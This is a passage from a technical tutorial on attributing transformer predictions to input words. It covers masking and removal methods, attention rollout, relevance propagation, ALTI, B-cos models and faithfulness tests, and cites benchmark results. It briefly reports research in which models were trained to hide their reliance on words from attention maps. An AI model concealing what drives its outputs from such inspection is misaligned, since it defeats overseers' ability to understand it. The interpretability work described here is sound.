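This is −1 in the either-word model and +1 in the both-words model. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) extends the idea to larger groups, dividing a model's output into AND effects, which require every word in a group, and OR effects, which require only one. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the natural extensions of the Shapley axioms to groups no longer determine a single set of scores, so someone has to choose between several reasonable definitions.

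Pairs of words matter a good deal in multiple-choice questions. For example, "mood" supports the answer only in combination with something in the premise. A 12-word sequence has 66 pairs, which is too many for a heat map, but the strongest can be listed. Comparing leave-one-out scores with Shapley values takes less computation than scoring every pair. A word with a high Shapley value and a leave-one-out score near zero probably has a substitute elsewhere in the text.

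### What takes the word's place

All of these methods need the model's output for a text with words missing, and BERT has no built-in way to represent a missing word. Each of the usual replacements creates an input unlike the ones it learned from:

- Deleting "hummed" leaves "the woman to herself", which isn't grammatical. It also moves every later token one position to the left, so the score includes the effect of the shift. *COFT* (2026) avoids the shift by replacing a phrase of k tokens with k mask tokens.
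- [MASK] keeps the positions, but pre-training masks only about 12% of tokens and ordinary fine-tuning masks none, while Shapley values require texts with half or all of their words masked.
- [PAD] in mid-sentence supplies a vector that BERT never learned to interpret, unless we switch off attention to it. In that case it doesn't matter which token stands there, because no other position receives anything from it.

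The replacement can affect the prediction more than the missing text does. *OmniTrace* (2026) tested ways of hiding a passage from a model that handles text, images, audio and video. Replacing every token with the average embedding lowered the response's log-probability by 1.70 per token, whichever passage was hidden. Using blank tokens instead lowered it by only 0.03, so almost all of the larger drop came from the unusual input.

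Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens on BERT and RoBERTa. They trained models with ten random seeds on film-review sentiment (SST-2) and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in each way, so any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal.

Replacing the token with [MASK] and switching off attention to it were the two best methods. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa, and the remaining methods often did much worse. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than [MASK] for BERT on film reviews, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than switching off attention for RoBERTa. Averaging the prediction over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points behind. The comparison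 didn't include [PAD] with attention left on.

They also explain why unnatural inputs are a problem even if we only want to describe one particular model. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only [MASK], so every word's score depends on the output for [MASK]. No training example determined what that output should be, so it depends largely on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Two models could therefore give identical outputs for every real word and still get different attribution scores.

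Papers in 2026 use different methods to remove inputs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* switches off attention, on the grounds that a substitute such as a black image patch still carries information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks "green" in "He is a green hand" and treats the mask as a neutral replacement that doesn't make the input unnatural. That is a strong assumption for any model that wasn't trained on masked text.

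### Confident answers to meaningless questions

Models can stay confident when a text stops making sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) using input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. They applied it to three models older than BERT, for reading comprehension, sentence inference and questions about images.

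Input reduction cut the reading-comprehension question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, input reduction left about two words of each reading-comprehension question. People who saw only the remaining words scored 31.7, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the full questions. People also showed little preference for these words over words left by random deletion.

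A reduced question about American football illustrates this for leave-one-out. The passage gives practice grounds for two teams, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model gave the same answer with a confidence of about 0.9. Leave-one-out would therefore leave "Broncos" uncoloured, which Feng and colleagues regard as a correct description of a faulty model.

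Leave-one-out maps also changed sharply as unimportant words were removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step, after the removal of a single word that had barely mattered. A map for the full question may therefore be a poor guide to which words matter in a slightly shorter version.

### A word that can go may still have been used

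A model that gives the same answer when its input is cut down to "did" may still have used the other words when they were present. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of concluding that the model ignored the removed words. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s, and it was right more than 99% of the time. An exhaustive search for the smallest input that preserves the answer keeps a single 8, but the network could not have been so accurate without counting all the 8s and 1s.

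DiffMask decides which words to drop based on information the model has already computed. Small classifiers take the model's internal vectors up to a given layer as input and predict which input tokens are unnecessary. Training rewards them for masking as many tokens as possible while keeping the output nearly the same. DiffMask replaces a masked token's embedding with a learned vector, since a vector of zeros might itself carry information.

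In the digit task, DiffMask couldn't drop anything at the embedding layer, where the vectors don't yet reflect which digits the query is about. One layer later, it dropped everything except the 8s and 1s. On a 24-layer BERT that answers questions about a passage, DiffMask needed 13 to 16 layers before it could discard "Santa Clara Marriott", where the Broncos stayed but didn't practise. Leave-one-out would probably give that name a score near zero, even though BERT carried it through more than half of its layers.

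DiffMask's classifiers are trained, so a powerful enough one could learn which words are unnecessary even if the model being explained hadn't. De Cao and colleagues keep the classifiers small, which reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out.

### Training the model on masked text

One way to make masked inputs less unfamiliar to a model is to include them in training. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

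Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, refined the training procedure. They leave half of each batch intact and mask the other half, drawing a new masking rate between 0% and 100% for each example. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts, but it needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. The larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two synthetic reasoning tasks.

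The difference is clearest when every word is masked. Only the text's length remains, so a model can do little better than always predict the most common label. Ordinary RoBERTa did worse than that, which means the masks themselves were distorting its predictions. After masked fine-tuning, it did about as well as always predicting that label. In a statistical test of the model's internal vectors, masked texts were consistently similar to the training data only after masked fine-tuning, with exceptions on a few datasets at 100% masking.

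They then compared attribution methods on the retrained model by masking the highest-scoring tokens first and measuring how much further accuracy fell than with random masking. A larger difference means a better method. Only signed scores distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it.

| Method | Film reviews, signed | Film reviews, unsigned | Synthetic reasoning, signed | Synthetic reasoning, unsigned |
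|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | – | 12.2 | – | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |

Leave-one-out did best on film reviews and tied with integrated gradients on the reasoning task. Most of its lead over gradient length on film reviews came from keeping the sign of each score, since the two methods' unsigned scores are only 4.4 points apart. The test probably favours leave-one-out, because both mask words. Madsen and colleagues don't include a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid on a model that can't handle masks.

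Masked fine-tuning also gives removal a clearer meaning. A model trained on many masked examples with their correct labels learns roughly how likely each label is given the remaining words. Leave-one-out then measures how much evidence a word adds to the others. Treating missing words this way is close to Lundberg and Lee's definition of a missing feature, which averages the output over the values the feature could have had. For COPA, the same premise words should be masked in both options' sequences, so the model learns to compare options given the same evidence.

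The main limitation is that the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may rely on different words than the original. Retraining is therefore unsuitable for explaining a BERT that is already in use.

#### Language models built for masking

The same idea can be used in pre-training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, anywhere from none to all of the tokens in a block of text are masked and the model learns to restore them, so it learns to treat [MASK] as a position with no information.

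Steerling's designers define a token's score as the leave-one-out change in the output when [MASK] replaces the token. They consider the score valid only if the model was trained on inputs masked in that way. But the system actually computes integrated gradients along a path from [MASK] to the real token. Training covers both ends of that path but not the blends in between, so it justifies leave-one-out scores better than integrated gradients.

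Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the averages of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It has other interpretability features besides masking, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on the score.

### Models behind an interface

Removal also suits commercial models that users can reach only through a company's interface, because it doesn't require gradients or internal vectors. The user edits the prompt and compares the outputs. But the user can't switch off attention to a word or insert a special embedding, since both require access to the model's internals. The user can only delete the word or replace it with a written placeholder, and both create unnatural inputs.

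If the interface returns only an answer, the user has to estimate probabilities by running the model repeatedly. Suppose a model chooses the good mood 80% of the time with the full question and 75% of the time without "hummed". The user would need more than 500 answers to each version of the question for that difference to be twice its standard error. Testing every word this way can take thousands of runs.

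*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated queries by training a substitute model. The substitute learns from the original model's past prompts and responses which sentences tend to go together. A second network uses the substitute to learn which prompt sentences matter for a chosen sentence of the response, and once trained it doesn't need access to the original model. The scores take much less computation, but they reflect patterns across many responses, so removing a sentence from the actual prompt is still the only direct check that a particular response depended on it.

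## Tracing relevance through the attention layers

We can draw BERT's attention weights as a heat map after one forward pass, whereas removing words takes dozens. For the good-mood option, we could colour each token by its attention weight from [CLS] in the last layer. But the smaller BERT has 144 heads, each with its own weights, and none of these weights depends on which output we want to explain.

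### A weight is not a contribution

An attention head multiplies a vector from each token, its value vector, by the attention weight and adds up the results. Suppose [CLS] attends to only two tokens, with these invented numbers:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of the vector it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| mood | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

A map of the weights would colour "she" most strongly, although "mood" adds a vector more than eight times as long.

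Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector corrects this mistake but doesn't account for the vector's direction. The vector from "mood" might lower the option score, or later layers might not use it. In the deeper layers, the vector at the position of "mood" also contains information from other tokens, so a large weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word "mood" mattered.

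### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 and 2020, researchers argued about whether attention weights show which inputs matter to a prediction, mostly using recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer. Bastings and Filippova summarise the experiments. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based scores, and could often find completely different weights that gave the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the weights directly and found that the largest ones often weren't on the vectors that mattered most to the prediction.

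Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed four tests for deciding when it can serve as one. In one test, they trained models to use different attention weights and found alternatives, which suggests that attention isn't always faithful. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little weight on chosen words while still relying on them. Anyone checking such a model with a map of its attention weights would miss those words.

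These experiments used recurrent networks, which limits what they show about BERT. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) observed that the internal vectors of such networks are very similar across positions, so it may not matter much which positions the network attends to. The task matters too, since random attention weights barely affect text classification, but uniform ones make translation much worse. A multiple-choice BERT is probably closer to the translation case, because it has to relate an option to a premise and [CLS] receives all its information through attention. The weights therefore matter to BERT's answer, but this doesn't make them good attribution scores. Even in translation, Ding and colleagues (2019) found that saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention weights did.

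Bastings and Filippova argue that saliency methods, such as gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion, are a simpler option overlooked in the dispute. These methods were designed to show developers which input words mattered to a prediction. They usually follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one step of it. Using attention instead saves little effort, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova still consider attention worth studying for other purposes, such as finding out what particular heads do.

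### Rollout and its blurring

Attention rollout tries to make the weights describe the whole network by multiplying them across layers. If [CLS] takes 0.5 of its information from "good" in one layer, and "good" took 0.4 of its own from "mood" in the layer below, this path gives "mood" 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices:

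```
Â_l     = I + average of the attention matrices in layer l
rollout = Â_12 · Â_11 · … · Â_1
```

The [CLS] row of the product gives the heat map.

Repeated multiplication blurs this map. For example, two tokens might each give 0.6 of their attention to themselves and 0.4 to the other. After we add the identity matrix and rescale each row to sum to 1, each token keeps 0.8 of its own information in a layer and takes 0.2 from the other.

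| Layers | Share from the token itself | Share from the other token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 0.499 |

After 12 layers, rollout gives the two tokens nearly equal scores. With less symmetrical weights, the scores may stay unequal, but the rows of the rollout matrix still become more alike, so the map for [CLS] approaches the map for every other position. Tokens that receive attention in every layer, such as [SEP], can then dominate the map.

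Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, identify another problem. Rollout doesn't distinguish positive from negative contributions, so paths that should cancel out can add up to a high score. Their own method replaces each attention matrix A_l with one that depends on the target output:

```
Ā_l = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇A_l × R_l)
```

Here ∇A_l is the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and R_l is the relevance of that weight, computed by a method described below. The formula multiplies the two entry by entry, so a head that attends strongly to "she" now adds nothing if that attention weight has no effect on the option score.

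Chefer and colleagues tested their method on images by masking the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0, compared with 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention. Using only the layer nearest the output still gave 18.0, so most of the improvement came from the gradients and relevance, not from combining layers.

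On film reviews, the relevance maps for BERT matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than attention rollout did, though this agreement measures only how plausible the maps are to people. The formula discards negative values, so the maps can't show that a word counted against an answer option.

### Passing relevance down through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, starts from the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way until it reaches the input. The total should stay the same at every layer, a property called conservation. For a linear layer, each input i receives relevance in proportion to what it added to each output j:

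```
R_i = Σ_j [ x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj ] × R_j
```

Suppose a neuron's value is 5 because one input added 6 and another added −1. Each input's share of the neuron's relevance is the amount it added divided by the neuron's value. If the neuron has relevance 10, the inputs receive 12 and −2, which add up to 10. In practice, a small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero, and any bias term receives its own share. Activation functions that act on one neuron at a time pass relevance through unchanged.

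In a multiple-choice BERT, the starting relevance is the option score. Because S_A = w · c_1, component k of the final [CLS] vector receives relevance w_k c_1k. All the relevance starts at [CLS] and reaches the words through the attention layers. To explain the score gap S_A − S_B, we start with S_A in option A's sequence and −S_B in option B's.

Relevance scores can satisfy conservation and still be unreasonably large. If a residual connection adds 101 and −100 to get 1, a relevance of 1 is split into scores of 101 and −100. These sum to 1, but each is far larger in magnitude than the relevance being split. Chefer and colleagues encountered this instability and rescaled the two branches to control it.

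Early methods for tracing relevance through transformers handled attention only partly. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) scored attention heads but did not trace relevance back to the input tokens. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) traced it to the tokens, using a first-order Taylor expansion for the softmax and layer normalisation.

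### Where conservation breaks

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found where relevance is lost or multiplies. They started from gradient × input, which can also be written as a rule for passing relevance from layer to layer, and checked whether each part of a transformer conserved the total relevance.

Layer normalisation fails badly. It subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by √(Var + ε), where Var is their variance and ε is a tiny constant. The relevance that gets through is

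```
Σ R(inputs) = [ ε / (Var + ε) ] × Σ R(outputs)
```

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, only about a millionth of the total gets through. This is why gradient × input is practically zero on BERT's summed embeddings.

In an attention head, gradient × input scores don't add up to the output, because a token affects the output through both its value vector and the attention weights. Suppose a token's vector is the single number x = 3, its value is also x, and its attention weight is 0.1x. The head's output is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. As a function of x, this output is 0.1x², so its gradient is 0.2x = 0.6, and gradient × input gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, twice the output.

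Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants. In the example, the weight stays at 0.3, the gradient is 0.3, and the token receives 0.9. In code, we only need to stop gradients from flowing through those two quantities and then compute ordinary gradient × input:

```
output     = attention_weights.detach() @ values
normalised = (x - mean) / std.detach()
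```

They tested this on transformer text classifiers by replacing every word with an unknown-word token, then revealing the highest-scoring words first. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as words are revealed, where higher is better.

| Method | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
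| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.663 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.659 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Constant normalisation only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain came from normalisation. Fixing attention alone made the IMDB result slightly worse. Fixing attention helped more in a second test on SST-2, which removed the least relevant words first and measured how much the output changed. In that test, the error fell from 1.78 with only the normalisation fix to 1.56 with both fixes.

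### What determined the attention weights

Treating attention weights as constants leaves out part of the explanation. Suppose "hummed" causes [CLS] to attend more to "mood". The constant-weight rule credits "mood" for the vector it sends to [CLS], but gives "hummed" no credit for increasing that attention. BERT may well match options to premises through such changes in attention.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced, also passes relevance through the weights. When an attention weight multiplies a value, each receives half of the product's relevance. The weight's half then has to pass through the softmax. Write z_i for the score of token i before the softmax and α_i for the resulting weight:

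```
R(z_i) = z_i × [ R(α_i) − α_i Σ_k R(α_k) ]
```

Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the weights have relevance 0.5 and −0.2. The first score receives 2 × (0.5 − 0.88 × 0.3) = 0.47, and the second receives 0. Each score is the product of a query and a key (Q and K in BERT's attention formula), so the rule for products gives half of the score's relevance to the query and half to the key.

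The softmax step turned a total relevance of 0.3 into 0.47, so it doesn't conserve relevance among its inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the difference to the share of relevance that goes to a bias term, because a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. For layer normalisation, AttnLRP keeps the constant factor, which Achtibat and colleagues derive from a Taylor expansion around zero.

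Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on several large models. They measured faithfulness as the area between two curves, one from removing the least relevant tokens first and the other from removing the most relevant first. When Llama 2 predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, rollout scored −3.49, far below both random relevance values (−0.07) and integrated gradients (4.05).

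#### A disagreement on BERT

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) criticises the halving rule with a small example, in which the inputs x_1 = 2, x_2 = 3 and x_3 = 4 are multiplied to give 24. If one network multiplies x_1 and x_2 first, the rule gives the three inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If another multiplies x_2 and x_3 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The two networks compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks.

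They also fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and compared each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, computed by switching off attention to one token at a time. "Gap" is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, and higher is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
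| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Constant weights agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST, especially when You et al. applied them in the middle and later layers. On IMDB the two correlations were nearly equal, and on SST AttnLRP had the slightly larger gap. Leave-one-out gives a score of zero to words that can substitute for each other, so a low correlation doesn't always mean the attribution is wrong.

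Computing both maps makes sense for a multiple-choice BERT, since they need only small changes to the same code. If a premise word ranks much higher in the AttnLRP map than in the other, it may have influenced where BERT attended. We can check this by editing the word.

### How much one token feeds another

Another approach keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but replaces the attention weights with better measurements of how much each token contributes to another's vector.

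ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in 2022, writes the output of an attention block at position i as a sum of vectors, y_i = Σ_j t_ij, with one vector for each token j. It treats the attention weights and normalisation factor as constants, as Ali and colleagues do. A token's contribution depends on how close its vector is to the whole sum:

```
c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − t_ij‖),   rescaled so that each row sums to 1
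```

The length here is the sum of the absolute values of the components.

Value zeroing measures how much token j affects position i in one layer. It sets token j's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at position i. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs, which measures how much the vector's direction has changed. Unlike ALTI, value zeroing includes the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer.

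The two can give quite different results. Suppose three tokens add the vectors (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which sum to (3, 1), and ignore the rest of the layer.

| Vector | Share by ordinary length | ALTI | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 55% | 60% | 93% |
| (1, 1) | 26% | 40% | 7% |
| (−1, 0) | 18% | 0% | 0.4% |

Using vector lengths alone gives the third token 18%, even though its vector points against the total. ALTI gives it 0%. Value zeroing gives most of the credit to the first token, because removing (3, 0) changes the output's direction a lot, while removing (1, 1) mainly shortens the output.

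Both methods produce one matrix per layer. Multiplying the matrices from the last layer to the first and taking the [CLS] row gives a score for each input token. But these scores show what went into the final [CLS] vector, not what raised the option score. Multiplying matrices across many layers can also blur the scores, as it does in rollout.

ALTI-Logit connects the scores to a particular output. It divides the output among the vectors that each attention block adds to the final position, then uses ALTI's matrices to trace those shares back to the input. The small networks between attention steps also add to the output, but ALTI-Logit doesn't trace their contributions back to tokens. Arras and colleagues didn't run it on BERT because BERT normalises after each block instead of before it, which would require substantial changes to the algorithm.

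They compared it with relevance propagation on 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose the singular or plural form of a verb. The quantity to be explained was the gap between the scores of the two forms. The table shows how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT, smaller version | GPT-2, smallest version | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |
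| Constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient length | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

No method did best on every model, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. On BERT, gradient length did as well as AttnLRP and far better than gradient × input, as it had in the test with planted words. On Llama, it was barely better than random. The test assumes that a model relies on the subject whenever it gets the verb right, so it measures faithfulness only indirectly.

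### Propagating the target through Llama

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces a direction backwards through the network instead of dividing up a number. It starts with the vector that the model multiplies by its final state to score a chosen word. The corresponding vector in a multiple-choice BERT is w. At each layer, the method treats the activations as fixed and finds the direction in the layer's input that would have the same effect. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction that reaches it.

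By default, the new method assigns half of the relevance passing through an attention head to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. AttnLRP's halving rule gives the same proportions, and the new method also uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax.

Jantsch and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B by setting token embeddings to zero. One test removed the highest-scoring tokens, and another kept only those. The table gives the difference between the areas under the two probability curves, so a higher value is better.

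| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

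Target propagation did best on all three tasks. Its lead was by far the largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Raw attention came close on reading comprehension, so it can evidently find a short passage that contains the answer, even though it can't show whether a word supported or opposed that answer.

The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the method most similar to target propagation, so it doesn't show whether target propagation improves on it. Target propagation's scores also don't add up to the output. On a measure of this discrepancy where 0 is perfect, it scored 0.73 and gradient × input scored 1.01. Applying target propagation to BERT would require new rules for the small networks between attention steps, because BERT's are designed differently from Llama's.

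### Models built to be decomposed

B-cos language models, introduced in 2025, change the model so that its contributions are easier to read. An ordinary unit computes w · x + b. A B-cos unit has no bias term and shrinks its output when the input points in a different direction from its weights:

```
output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x),   with w scaled to length 1 and B > 1
```

Suppose x has length 10 and B = 2. If the cosine between x and w is 0.9, the output is 8.1 instead of 9. If the cosine is 0.1, the output is 0.1 instead of 1. Training therefore favours weights that line up with the inputs they respond to.

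For any input, the whole network then amounts to one matrix multiplied by that input, W(x)x. Each token's part of the product is its contribution, and the contributions add up to the output without a baseline or a special rule for each layer. But W(x) also depends on the words. Calculating the contributions this way treats the matrix as fixed, so a word that mainly affects the matrix can get too little credit, as happens when attention weights are treated as constant.

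Conversion and fine-tuning can turn an existing BERT into a B-cos model. As with masked fine-tuning, the explanation then applies only to the new model.

### What each method costs

The table gives the approximate number of passes for one option's sequence of n tokens.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, rollout | 1 | 0 |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 | 0 |
| Value zeroing | n + 1 | 0 |
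| Relevance propagation with constant weights, AttnLRP | 1 | 1 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 1 | 2 (gradients and relevance) |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 1 | 1 |
| B-cos model, after conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |

For the humming question, whose two sequences have 16 and 13 tokens, value zeroing takes about 31 forward passes, while AttnLRP takes two forward and two backward passes. Arras and colleagues' implementation of AttnLRP as a modified gradient × input ran almost twice as fast on BERT as LXT, the original toolbox. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the individual operations that the software records during the forward pass, so a new architecture doesn't need its own implementation.

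One backward pass gives the relevance of every token at every layer, but not how much relevance passed from one position to another. Finding those connections requires treating each internal vector as a separate target, which makes 192 targets for 16 tokens and 12 layers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reduces the number of backward passes by packing many targets into one batch, and leaves out targets and connections with very little relevance.

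## Testing whether the scores are faithful to the model

Two attribution methods can rank the words of the humming question differently, and researchers can't check the rankings against a record of what BERT relied on, because no such record exists. They instead test for consequences that should follow if a map is faithful. It makes sense to start with the easiest tests, which need only some extra passes through the model, before training new models or writing new questions.

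### Scrambling the weights

A map that reflects what BERT learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network can't have learned any real relation between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

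Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero whenever they pass back through a ReLU, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, failed too. Both methods produce maps that resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

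Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. When Adebayo and colleagues displayed the absolute values of the scores, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomized several blocks of the network. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so black pixels score 0 whatever the weights are.

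Embeddings, unlike images, have no outline for the scores to preserve. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) scrambled the weights of a BERT that classifies film reviews and found that the integrated gradients scores changed. The median cosine similarity between the old and new scores was close to zero, with or without multiplying by the distance from the baseline. They suggest that positive and negative components cancel when summed for each token, which removes most of the input's own pattern. They used only about ten examples, but the result is a good reason not to reject integrated gradients for BERT based on how its maps look for images.

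For the humming question, we can replace the final vector w with random numbers, then scramble layer 12, layer 11 and so on, comparing the signed scores with the originals each time. This needs several random draws, because a single draw can produce a ranking similar to the original by chance. With 14 words, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.28.

Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness, since random scores would pass it easily. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the usual similarity measure for image maps favours noisy maps, because uncorrelated maps get very low similarity. They also compared the test with occlusion, where guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation were much better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients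 at finding the regions that affected the output. Yet guided backpropagation did worse than all three when the weights were scrambled.

Moreover, a faithful map shouldn't change completely when some layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, scrambled layers above them can't make it affect the output. Residual connections also carry information past a scrambled layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of an image network with such connections, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. BERT has residual connections too, so scrambling one of its layers may leave much of the computation intact.

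The task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the test on specially constructed images, where one object determines the label and another doesn't. The scrambling test is therefore useful for catching a method, or a bug in the code, that ignores the weights, but it isn't a good way to rank the methods that pass.

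### Deleting the top words

The next test asks whether the highest-scoring words affect the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two measures, both based on the probability p of the option the model originally chose:

```
comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the top words)
sufficiency       = p(full input) − p(top words alone)
```

A good map has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top words weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly preserve it.

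Suppose BERT gives the good-mood option a probability of 0.82 on the full humming question. We take the top three words from each of two maps and replace any words we remove with [MASK] in both options' sequences. The probabilities are invented.

| Top three words | p without them | p with them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hummed, good, mood | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
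| a, in, mood | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The second map does better on both measures, even though the first looks more sensible. This result would be evidence that BERT used the article "a" as a shortcut. The second map's top words include none from the premise, so a probability of 0.80 with those words alone suggests that BERT hardly needed the premise.

The test result can depend on how many words we remove. In the earlier model where either "hummed" or "smiled" is enough, removing only the top word changes nothing. ERASER therefore averages over several cut-offs, removing or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The smallest cut-offs are crude on a short question, since 1% of 28 tokens is less than one token.

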